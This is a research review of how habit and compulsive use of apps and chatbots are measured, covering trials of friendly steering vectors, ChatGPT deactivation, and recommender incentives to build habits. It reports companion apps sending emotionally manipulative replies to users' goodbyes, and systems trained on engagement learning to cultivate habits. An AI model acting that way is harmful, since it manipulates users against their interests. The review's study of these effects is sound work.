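Researchers most often measure habit with self-report questionnaires. The Self-Report Habit Index has 12 items, such as "I do this behavior without thinking", and people rate how far they agree with each. Researchers used it in 88 per cent of the 136 studies in one meta-analysis, and Lally and colleagues' ratings also came from it. A four-item short form, the Self-Report Behavioral Automaticity Index, asks whether people do something automatically, without thinking, without having to consciously remember, and before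 they realise they are doing it.

These questions cover symptoms that people can notice, so answering them requires little insight into causes. Scores also relate to behaviour as expected. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, frequency and a stable setting both predicted higher automaticity for exercise, hand-washing, smoking and taking medication. But people may remember their most automatic actions worst. In the popcorn and M&M experiment, the three-day group averaged 4.3 on the short form and the one-day group 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

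The psychologist Benjamin Gardner distinguishes starting an action automatically from carrying it out automatically. One person might open a chatbot without thinking and then write a careful question, while another might decide to watch one video and then scroll for an hour. "I use this app without thinking" could describe either person, so self-report items about apps need careful wording.

Addiction scales ask about different things. The most widely used one for social media is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. *Prevalence and factors associated with social media addiction among undergraduate students* describes its six items, which cover six components of addiction:

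- salience, or preoccupation with use
- mood modification, or using the app to change how one feels
- tolerance, or needing more use over time
- withdrawal, or distress when use stops
- conflict with other people or with one's own aims
- relapse after attempts to cut down

Relapse and conflict come closest to compulsive use as defined earlier. Salience and withdrawal have more to do with wanting, and a growing habit stock could produce something like tolerance in a person who has no wish to stop. A total score adds all six, so two people with the same total may have quite different problems. Scales for attachment to chatbots raise further questions because they measure something more like a relationship.

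A high score is also not a diagnosis. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* notes that neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises social network addiction as a disorder. Estimates of how common it is can still be high. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a pooled rate of 18.4 per cent across 51 studies of university students, and a survey in Singapore that classified 29.5 per cent of students as at risk.

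Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood got a much lower figure in 2025 from a sample meant to represent American adults. According to Nautilus' *You may not need to slow your scroll*, they asked 380 people who used Instagram at least monthly about symptoms such as withdrawal and conflict, and how mindlessly they used the app. About 18 per cent agreed that they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2 per cent had enough symptoms to count as at risk.

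Roughly nine people called themselves addicted for every one whom the symptom scale flagged. Many of them may have meant that they open Instagram often and without thinking, which is habit. The scale could also miss people whose use troubles them in only one or two ways. Asking a user directly whether they have tried to cut down, and what happened, would be more informative for modeling that user.

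Neither kind of questionnaire is a substitute for a log. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 44 studies with about 52,000 people, in which logged media use had a correlation of only 0.38 with self-reported use and 0.25 with scales of problematic use. The first figure shows that people estimate their own use poorly. The second is less of a concern, because a compulsion scale should not simply track minutes. *When time slows down* also makes the point that two people can spend equal time on social media even if only one of them has a problem.

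### Predictability in usage logs

If a habit ties an action to a cue, the context should predict when a person will act. Buyalskaya and colleagues measure this predictability in 12 million gym visits and 40 million opportunities for hospital staff to wash their hands. They fit a separate model to each person and test it on about 15 per cent of that person's record, which they had set aside. The gym models use the day of the week, the month, the time since the last visit and recent attendance. A standard score for such models is how often they rank a day with a visit above a day without one, which guessing would do half the time.

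Unlike a count of visits, this score doesn't rise with a lasting taste for exercise, because it compares a person's days with one another. On Mondays, 57 per cent of gym members were more likely to visit and 11 per cent were less likely. Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* reports that 69 per cent favoured the same days each week. Buyalskaya and colleagues treat a habit as formed once the person's predictability levels off. This typically took months for the gym and weeks for hand-washing, though some hospital staff probably already had the habit when recording began.

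A person can be predictable without having a habit. Someone who deliberately attends a class every Tuesday is easy to predict, and so is someone whose job leaves only Tuesdays free. The method also works badly for extremely regular people, because the models have few exceptions to learn from. Buyalskaya and colleagues therefore exclude members who attended on more than 90 per cent of days and staff who washed their hands more than 80 per cent of the time. Some of the strongest habits may be in the excluded group. An app could partly avoid this problem by predicting the hour of use instead of the day.

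A more elaborate habit measure may not predict behaviour any better. In *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems*, a model that computed habit strength predicted whether people would brush their teeth the next day better than a survey did, but no better than simple summaries of past brushing. Computing habit strength is worthwhile mainly if it helps predict what happens when something changes, such as the cue.

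Checking sessions, in which someone opens an app for a few seconds to see whether there is anything new, can help identify what triggers a habit. Sessions that cluster around the same moments, such as getting into bed or boarding a bus, suggest a habit cued by those moments. Sessions just after a notification may depend entirely on the notification. Turning notifications off would help separate the two, because a habit with its own cue should persist.

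Some openings might persist for another reason, since a person who no longer gets alerts may check deliberately to avoid missing a message. People who switch notifications off themselves may also be trying to cut down, so a fair test would require switching notifications off for randomly chosen users. Frequent checking is also weak evidence of compulsion. In a two-week study of 27 people that Buyalskaya and colleagues describe, logged phone-checking did not correlate with scores on a 27-item scale of problem phone use.

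### Fitting addiction theory to short-video logs

The short-video study by Xu and colleagues uses a version of the economists' habit stock. One of their datasets has about a million views by 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform. The other covers 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, almost all of whom saw the same 3,327 videos. For each view, they estimate

p = aC − ½bC² + wCT.

Here p is the preference score, the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video the person watched. C is the logarithm of the watch time, and T is a discounted sum of C over earlier videos in the session. The parameter a is the initial benefit of watching, b is how fast that benefit wears off, and w is how strongly earlier watching raises the benefit of watching now. Xu and colleagues call w the intensity of addiction and a/b its duration.

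The value of w was positive in both datasets, and the durations were 6.7 and 4.9 minutes. It was close to zero for people with fewer than 100 views, highest for those with 100 to 200, and moderate for those with more than 300, whose addictive phase lasted longer.

There are reasons to doubt that w measures addiction in an individual. Watch time is on both sides of the equation, because it determines both C and the share of the video watched. If the platform shows shorter videos to people who have been watching for longer, each second of viewing completes more of a video, so w could be positive without any change in the user. The stock also resets to zero after a 60-minute gap, so it cannot represent a habit that carries over from one night to the next.

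Even within a session, the stock T depends almost entirely on a single video, because in the main analysis its weights fall by 90 per cent from one video to the next. As printed, the formula gives most weight to the first video of the session, although a decaying stock should give most weight to the latest. The ratio a/b is the point at which the benefit of watching one video peaks if T is zero, so it is an odd measure of how long an addictive phase lasts.

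Xu and colleagues also estimate w for each user separately and count anyone with a positive estimate as addicted. A user whose true w is zero has about an even chance of a positive estimate, so this rule would wrongly include many unaffected people. They report that younger users are significantly more affected, giving 35.9 per cent for the young, 34.1 for the middle-aged and 30.0 for the old. These figures add up to 100, so they may be shares of the addicted group rather than rates within each age group.

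The fitted equation then serves as the reward for training AddictSim, a language model that simulates viewers by using their recent viewing to predict how long they will watch a video. Training uses the average parameters first, then each user's own. AddictSim's error in predicting session length was 11 to 12 per cent lower than that of the best alternative training method, but for single videos the improvement was about 3 per cent or less.

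In simulations, reordering the feed to include more varied and less popular videos cut the duration of addiction from 6.7 to about 2.3 minutes and made w negative. But the same equation both trained the simulated viewers and measured their addiction, so the result needs a test on real people. Viewers might also have watched less simply because the videos suited them less.

### Combining three measurements for one user

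Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bedtime viewer watches for an average of 60 minutes a day, with a daily standard deviation of 25 minutes. A researcher wants to know how much lower the viewer's average use would be in the week after a week-long block. This drop is a measure of state dependence for one person.

Among similar users, the drop averages 10 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 8 between people. The viewer's automaticity score is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the predictability of the viewer's log is 1 standard deviation above average. Suppose each measure has a correlation of 0.3 with the drop, and their errors are unrelated. The expected drop for this viewer is then

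10 + 8 × 0.3 × (1.5 + 1.0) / 1.09 = 15.5 minutes.

The 1.09 corrects for the overlap between the two measures. The remaining standard deviation is 7.3 minutes, so the questionnaire and the log have barely reduced the uncertainty.

Next, the researcher blocks the app for a week. The viewer watched for 60 minutes a day in the week before and watches for 35 in the week after, a drop of 25. Each weekly average is based on only seven days, so the standard error of the drop is 25 × √(2/7) = 13.4 minutes. Taken alone, the pause gives a 95 per cent range from −1 to 51 minutes. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives

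(15.5/7.3² + 25/13.4²) / (1/7.3² + 1/13.4²) = 17.7 minutes,

with a range from about 5 to 30.

Even this range is optimistic, because it assumes that one day's viewing is independent of the next, which would not hold during a stressful fortnight at work. It also relies on the correlations of 0.3, and the findings of Nebe and colleagues suggest that the true values could be lower. If both were zero, the estimate would be 14 minutes, with a range from about 1 to 27. Four separate pauses would halve the standard error of the direct measurement, but would require blocking the app for four weeks.

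The estimate also doesn't show whether the viewing is compulsive. To judge that, the researcher would need to know whether the viewer had asked for the block and then removed it early.

### The double use of a habit measure

The same estimate could help a platform weaken a habit or profit from it. Xu and colleagues present AddictSim as a tool against addiction, but they write that in industry "the same underlying addictive mechanisms can be leveraged to optimize platform growth". For adult users, they suggest scheduling videos to keep people coming back without burning them out. They reason that similar content tires people, although in their own simulation similar content kept people watching.

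In the diagram, measuring habit adds an arrow from habit to the system's action, so the system can treat people differently according to how strong their habits are. In the gym study, more predictable members responded less to a programme that encouraged attendance. They may have had stronger habits, or may already have been going as often as they could. Either way, a gym could save money by offering incentives only to less predictable members.

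A feed could keep its best videos for users who might leave and show weaker ones to users who will probably open the app anyway. A system trained to maximize total use could learn to do this without a questionnaire or an explicit habit score, because the regularity of each user's past sessions is already in the log.

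## Experiments on dependence with conversational AI

Developers can make a chatbot act like a friend. Unlike a list of videos, it can joke, ask about the user's day and beg the user to stay when they say goodbye. Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether this behavior makes people more attached to a chatbot or keeps them talking for longer. The largest experiment measured wanting and liking separately, which can't be done with usage logs.

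### A dial for friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built a chatbot whose friendliness they could set like a dial. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. The researchers used pairs of friendly and formal replies to train one more list, called a steering vector. Adding the vector at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes formal ones more likely. Steering strength is the number that multiplies the vector. (The paper writes it as λ, but it has nothing to do with the effect of habit on use.)

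At a steering strength of +1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experience and disclosed more about itself as a conversation went on. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Steering is harder for users to undo than a written instruction. In simulated tests, requests to change tone moved strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, but moved models given only written instructions by about four points.

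The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each to one of five steering strengths, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Participants talked to their model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also separately randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory had little effect on most outcomes.

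Another 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies. Comparisons between one conversation and a month of conversations are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons between steering strengths.

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. At first they found friendly models (those with a positive steering strength) 11 points more engaging than formal ones (those with a negative steering strength). By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the friendly models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest came from ratings of the formal models, which rose by 0.19 points per session. Participants did not find the friendly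 models more helpful. Because the gap in engagement shrank, a company that chose between chatbots based on first conversations would overestimate the lasting appeal of a friendly manner.

Every Friday, participants also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and treat it as a sign of wanting. Distress averaged 6 points higher for the friendly models. It rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week on average, and rose faster at higher steering strengths. By the end, people who had talked to friendly models put their chance of seeking AI companionship in future 6 points higher than the others did. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this estimate a month later.

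Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a friendliness strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers rated 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. People might therefore become more attached to a slightly friendlier version of such a model, while a much friendlier one could put them off.

### Wanting more and liking less

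Kirk and colleagues then looked for participants whose wanting and liking had moved in opposite directions. They estimated each participant's trends in separation distress and in ratings of the model, and sorted participants by the direction of the two trends.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23 per cent who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit the pattern that some theories of addiction describe. But wanting rose for 68.2 per cent of participants and liking fell for 41.1 per cent, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28 per cent would show both (0.682 × 0.411). The observed share is lower because wanting and liking tended to move together. The main classification ignores the size of the trends, so it counts even someone whose ratings slipped by a point or two.

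The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence, because chance should affect all the groups equally. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly model instead of a formal one; the published odds ratio implies shares of roughly 25 and 21 per cent. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly model and people who discussed policy with a formal one. About 27 per cent of the first group showed the pattern against 18 per cent of the second, or one extra case for every 11 people. The smaller difference is only just significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test, while the larger one is much less likely to be due to chance.

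Another reason for caution is that most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. They could have been sad about losing it without having wanted it more with each use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that friendliness raises separation distress, but weaker evidence that wanting builds up with repeated use.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But the friendly and formal models did not differ significantly overall, partly because the coldest version also received many goodbyes.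 Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness rather than attachment.

None of these measures shows whether people would have come back on their own, because the study set the timetable and paid participants £12 an hour to keep to it. An advantage of the timetable is that every group had the same number of sessions at similar times. Under the repetition rule, a friendly model and a formal one would therefore have built equally strong habits, so repetition alone can't explain why people who talked to the friendly one were sadder to stop. That is a good reason to include wanting as a separate node in a diagram of chatbot use. The researchers also ran a weekly task about participants' willingness to continue in the study, which they are reporting separately.

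The friendly models improved people's mood slightly more than the formal ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. Steering had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, range −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, range −0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but very small benefits over four weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations), but were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI once.

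### Two weeks without AI

Taking a chatbot away can test for habit more directly, provided researchers measure what people do when they get it back. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about half of 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to give them up for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. People in the two-week group earned $80 if they complied.

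The trial focused mainly on loneliness, which fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among participants who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for one day. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but mood and working hours did not change detectably. Two weeks after access returned, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The loneliness result is notable because 84 per cent of participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, not company. Some said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI.

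The researchers also measured use in the two weeks after the block. People who had gone without AI for 14 days reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference in time, messages or sessions.

In the phone experiment of Allcott and colleagues, about a third of the reduction in use remained after the payments ended. If ChatGPT habits followed the same pattern, someone who had used it for 15 minutes a day, the minimum for joining the trial, would use it for about 5 minutes less each day after the break, or about 70 minutes less over two weeks. Recorded time in the two-week group fell by 68 minutes compared with the period before the experiment. However, the difference from the one-day group had a p-value of 0.80, so this fall is not evidence that the longer break reduced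 later use.

The trial can't rule out such an effect either. The published coefficient and p-value imply a 95 per cent range for time from about −1.0 to 0.8 standard deviations, wide enough to include both zero and the self-reported reduction. The estimate for sessions is more precise, with a range from about −0.22 to 0.15. The two-week break therefore probably did not make people open ChatGPT much less often, but a modest after-effect remains possible.

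Several things could explain why the reports and the records disagree. Participants described their use of AI in general, while the records covered only ChatGPT. Just over half of those who entered the trial shared their records. People who had recently earned $80 for abstaining may also have felt they ought to be using AI less. The paper describes a sustained reduction in AI use, but that conclusion depends on the self-reports.

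Dropout was higher in the one-day group, where 74 per cent completed the main trial's final survey, compared with 86 per cent of the two-week group. The main estimates rely on the assumption that measured characteristics account for any difference between those who dropped out and those who stayed. An alternative method of adjusting for dropout gave similar results for loneliness, but the effect of dropout on the usage comparison is harder to judge.

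Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the effect didn't vary with daily minutes of use. This doesn't fit a simple habit stock, because a stock that halves in about 12 days would depend on recent use and hardly at all on use two years ago. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over time. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to how long they have used it.

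### Four weeks of assigned conversation

Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an earlier trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and participants could talk for longer if they wanted. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

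People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This doesn't show that heavy use causes dependence, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy use. Someone who was becoming dependent, or whose friends had moved away, would probably talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have changed without one.

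The effect of voice on time spent with the AI is better established, because participants were randomly assigned to voice or text. Those given the engaging voice used the AI for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text.

Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This is harder to interpret, since the voice affected how long people talked. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is unusually keen for the text group, but six minutes is about average for people using the engaging voice. Comparing the two would make voice look less habit-forming even if it had no effect on dependence.

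Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and barely changed over the four weeks. The phone estimates of ρ and λ imply that a new activity would take up about a third more time after three weeks if nothing else changed. Flat use is only weak evidence against rapid habit growth, because most people did little more than the study asked, nearly half already used ChatGPT several times a week, and any growing habit might have offset fading novelty. After the first week, scores for dependence and problematic use were also close to the minimum of 1, at 1.45 and 1.20.

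### Replies to a goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. The paper calls these "real farewells", although only the apps were real and the users were simulated.

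Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies to users' goodbyes used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, implying that the chatbot would suffer, or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used these tactics, which shows that a companion app can be built without them.

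To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive a randomly chosen reply. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral reply and longer after each of the five manipulative ones. The most effective reply, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, kept them for 98 seconds. A follow-up experiment found that this reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to require a relationship or a habit.

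People mostly stayed out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had replied to a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, often politely.

This is strong evidence that a well-timed message can extend a conversation after someone has said they are leaving. The effect fits the definition of temptation better than that of habit, and it adds little time. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real chatbot conversations, in which between 11.5 and 23 per cent of conversations included a goodbye. At those rates, an extra 82 seconds per goodbye would add only 9 to 19 seconds to the average conversation. The figure would be higher for long conversations, where goodbyes are more common.

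The experiment did not measure whether people returned the next day, and participants said goodbye because they were instructed to. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Pleading raised this rating from 46 out of 100 to 70, and refusing to let the user go raised it to 74. The curiosity hook, the most effective tactic, did not raise it, so a company could use it without much risk of driving users away, at least if people behave as they predicted.

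### The dispute over chatbot addiction

The strongest accounts of compulsive use are self-reports. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums and identified three patterns. Some people became absorbed in role-playing stories, others in a chatbot they treated as a friend or partner, and others in endless questions and answers. Many described standard symptoms of behavioural addiction. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, these included thinking about the chatbot at the expense of other activities and failing to quit.

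Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", ranked posts by how closely they matched, and kept those that described addictive use. A sample chosen this way will contain addiction symptoms however rare they are among users in general. It can't show how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused it. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a news release from the University of British Columbia, where Shen is a doctoral student, suggests that chatbot design may be partly to blame. The posts make that plausible, but the researchers didn't compare these users with people who used the same chatbots without trouble.

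*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more sceptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots and found that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. Under the review's criteria, attachment requires more than fondness or frequent use. A person must want to stay close to the other party, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and feel distress when separated. Problematic use requires a loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite conflict and harm.

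The records of the review's original literature search did not survive, so the researchers reconstructed their selection, and they describe the 12 studies as non-exhaustive. Their finding that existing studies haven't established addiction does not rule addiction out. Shen and colleagues accept the danger of treating everyday behaviour as an illness, but reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people.

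The dispute is partly about definitions. One study covered by *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that people find hard to break. Under that definition, evidence of attachment is already partial evidence of addiction. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* distinguishes attachment from addiction and argues that a high score on a chatbot dependence scale should not automatically count as addiction or harm. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work emails could score highly on some questions without wanting to stop.

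Reactions to losing a companion are also hard to interpret. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users expressed grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this to withdrawal, but notes that it may not be a diagnosable condition. People also grieve for friends, so grief alone doesn't establish addiction. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes separating dependence on what AI can do from attachment to a particular companion.

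Emotional attachment and habit could have opposite effects on use. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describes a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users, in which updates and glitches broke people's trust and led them to abandon the relationship. A habit cued by bedtime might have survived such an update, because it would not depend on the companion seeming like the same character.

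By the sceptics' definitions, the experiments support only part of the case for dependence. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress directly, and their questions about wanting to discuss problems with the AI come close to measuring whether people turn to it in distress. None of the four experimental projects tested whether people use a chatbot as a secure base. A friendly manner therefore seems to cause some signs of attachment, but it is too early to say that it produces attachment in the full sense.

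The evidence for loss of control is weaker. In the deactivation trial, 81 per cent of those in the two-week group who finished the main trial complied fully, which suggests that ordinary heavy users can do without AI for a fortnight if someone pays them. This result is weak evidence about compulsive users, because the trial accepted only people who were willing to abstain for $40 a week. The Reddit posts, in contrast, come from people who say they tried to stop and failed. They make it likely that compulsive chatbot use exists but don't show how common it is, and the three patterns may be too different to share a single diagnosis. None of the experiments specifically recruited people who had already tried to quit.

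## When a system trained on engagement gains from building habits

In the chatbot experiments, researchers decided how friendly the system would be or which farewell message it would send. Training on engagement would produce such behaviour only if it raised the system's score. The path test showed that the diagram admits a control incentive for habit if the objective counts tomorrow's use, but this only partly settles whether building habits would raise the score.

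### What the path test leaves out

The test covers a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the test can apply to a recommender that acts thousands of times. Finding a path through habit still leaves several questions unanswered.

The test does not show whether past exposure raises or lowers engagement. The diagram for a viewer who tires of action films has the same arrows as the diagram for habit, but a system would gain by keeping that viewer's past exposure low. The test also does not measure how much the system would gain or distinguish harmful habits from useful ones. A language app that gets people to practise every morning has the same diagram as an app that keeps them up at night.

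A control incentive can also exist without changing what the system does. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a stricter standard for influence on users' opinions. A recommender "exploits" this influence if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations didn't affect users' interests. For habit, the standard would compare the system with one trained the same way in a world where tonight's use doesn't affect tomorrow's habit.

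By this standard, a system gains from building habits when four conditions hold:

1. Its actions affect habit.
2. Habit raises later use.
3. Later use counts, either in training or when the company chooses between versions.
4. Some actions build more habit per minute of use than others.

Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment supports the first two conditions if the after-effects they found count as habit. Whether the third holds depends on the company. The fourth is needed because if every minute of use built the same amount of habit, the action that brought the most use tonight would also bring the most use later, and the system would choose it whether or not habits existed. It would still build habits, but only as a side effect.

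The repetition rule gives a theoretical reason to expect the fourth condition to hold. Under this rule, a habit grows each time someone responds to a cue, however long the response lasts. Eight five-minute visits prompted by the same cue would therefore build more habit than one forty-minute film. None of the experiments described so far measured habit growth per minute for different kinds of content.

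### A choice between ten minutes and eight

Suppose a recommender has to choose what to promote to a user for the next three weeks. Action A, perhaps a series of documentaries the user has asked for, adds 10 useful minutes a day and builds no habit. Action B, perhaps a stream of short clips with a nightly notification, adds 8 minutes a day, all of which add to the habit stock. The numbers and the assumption that A has no after-effects are illustrative.

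A scores higher if the system counts only those three weeks. But based on the phone experiment's estimates, each minute that adds to the stock eventually leads to 1.96 minutes in total, so B yields about 15.7 minutes in the long run.

With a discount factor of β per three-week period, the value of B is

8 × [1 + βλρ / (1 − βρ(1 + λ))].

Setting this equal to 10 and solving for β gives

β = 0.25 / (λρ + 0.25ρ(1 + λ)) ≈ 0.495.

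This is about 0.967 per day. B therefore scores higher when a minute three weeks from now counts for more than about half as much as a minute now.

The least precise measurement in the phone experiment affects the threshold for β less than it affects B's long-run yield. The two alternative values considered earlier would put the yield at 13 or 24 minutes, but would move the threshold only to 0.54 or 0.45. The threshold depends mostly on how much use rises in the first few weeks after the push.

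The assumption about A matters more. If A's minutes built half as much habit as B's, the threshold would rise to 0.86 per period, or 0.993 per day. If they built more than about 59 per cent as much, A would win even if the system gave the distant future full weight.

A company could also end up with B by testing the two versions against each other, for example by giving A to one group of users and B to another for several months.

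| Extra minutes per day | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 | Weeks 7–9 | Weeks 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Version B | 8 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 13.7 |

A three-week test would favour A. A six-week test would favour A on total use but B on use in the final three weeks. By nine weeks, B would be ahead on both measures. The Spotify test described in the first section lasted 60 days, which would be just long enough for B to lead on total use here.

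### How short-sighted training can still favour habits

The experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* show that a system could still learn to prefer B even if its training rewarded only tonight's use. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and it examines which changes to training can reveal one.

In one experiment, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor was zero, so training gave no weight to the next step. The agent should therefore have learned to defect, and it did when trained with an ordinary learning algorithm.

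The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning systems. It trains many copies of an agent in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but agents that had cooperated earlier tended to score better when they were compared. A company that keeps the best-performing version of its product applies the same kind of selection.

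Cooperation sometimes emerged without selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even with a discount factor of zero and no outer process. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, which earned 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, which earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked at least as good as defection, although defecting would have earned half a point more at any given moment.

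A recommender could make the same mistake with A and B. Users who have had B for months use the app for 15.7 extra minutes a day, compared with 10 for those who have had A. A system that compares these averages will choose B even if its objective is only to maximise tonight's use. If it switched some of the B users to A, their use would at first rise to 17.7 minutes, because they would still have the habits they formed with B. Randomly assigning A or B to each user each night would therefore remove much of the error.

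The paper also simulates a news recommender in which users have interests and a "loyalty" that determines how often they visit. Population-based training sped up improvement in the recommender's predictions, along with changes in users' interests and the mix of users. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60 per cent accuracy. The researchers built both kinds of change into the simulation, and loyalty depended on how well the top article suited the user, not on repetition. The result is therefore good evidence about what selection can do, but it doesn't show that selection builds habits.

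### Why a far-sighted system may miss the gain

A system can also fail to learn that building habits would increase its reward. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* why reinforcement learning has difficulty with hidden, slowly changing properties of users. A recommender may influence a user over 10,000 to 100,000 recommendations, but the lasting effect of any one of them is tiny compared with differences in the immediate response. The system also has to infer the user's state from behaviour, and the state's effect on behaviour is small and noisy.

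The habit left by a single evening is much harder to detect than the extra viewing that evening. Suppose B adds 8 minutes on one night, and a user's daily viewing has a standard deviation of 25 minutes, as in the invented example of the bedtime viewer. Detecting the 8 minutes by the earlier standard, a difference of two standard errors, would take about 80 users in each of two groups. But the habit from that evening raises use by only 0.13 minutes a day over the next three weeks. Detecting that would take about 14,000 users in each group, even if day-to-day variation were the only source of noise.

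Discounting adds to the difficulty because programmers often apply it to each recommendation instead of each day. Mladenov and colleagues use factors of 0.95 and 0.99 per recommendation in their simulations. At 50 recommendations a day, a factor of 0.99 per recommendation is equivalent to 0.61 per day, far below the 0.967 at which the system starts to prefer B. To reach that threshold, the factor per recommendation would have to be about 0.9993.

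In the paper's main simulation, the recommender chooses between two kinds of item. "Choc" is immediately appealing but lowers the user's satisfaction with the service over time, while "Kale" is less appealing but raises it. Satisfaction affects how much the user engages with either kind. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimate of satisfaction, ten training runs produced nearly the same values for both choices over most of the range, and the policies were very poor.

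The proposed remedy is to make the system commit to one kind of item for several steps in a row. Five servings of Kale have a larger combined effect than one, so the difference between the choices is easier to detect despite the noise. With a discount factor of 0.99, this nearly doubled performance in the best case. Penalizing switches between the two kinds of item helped less.

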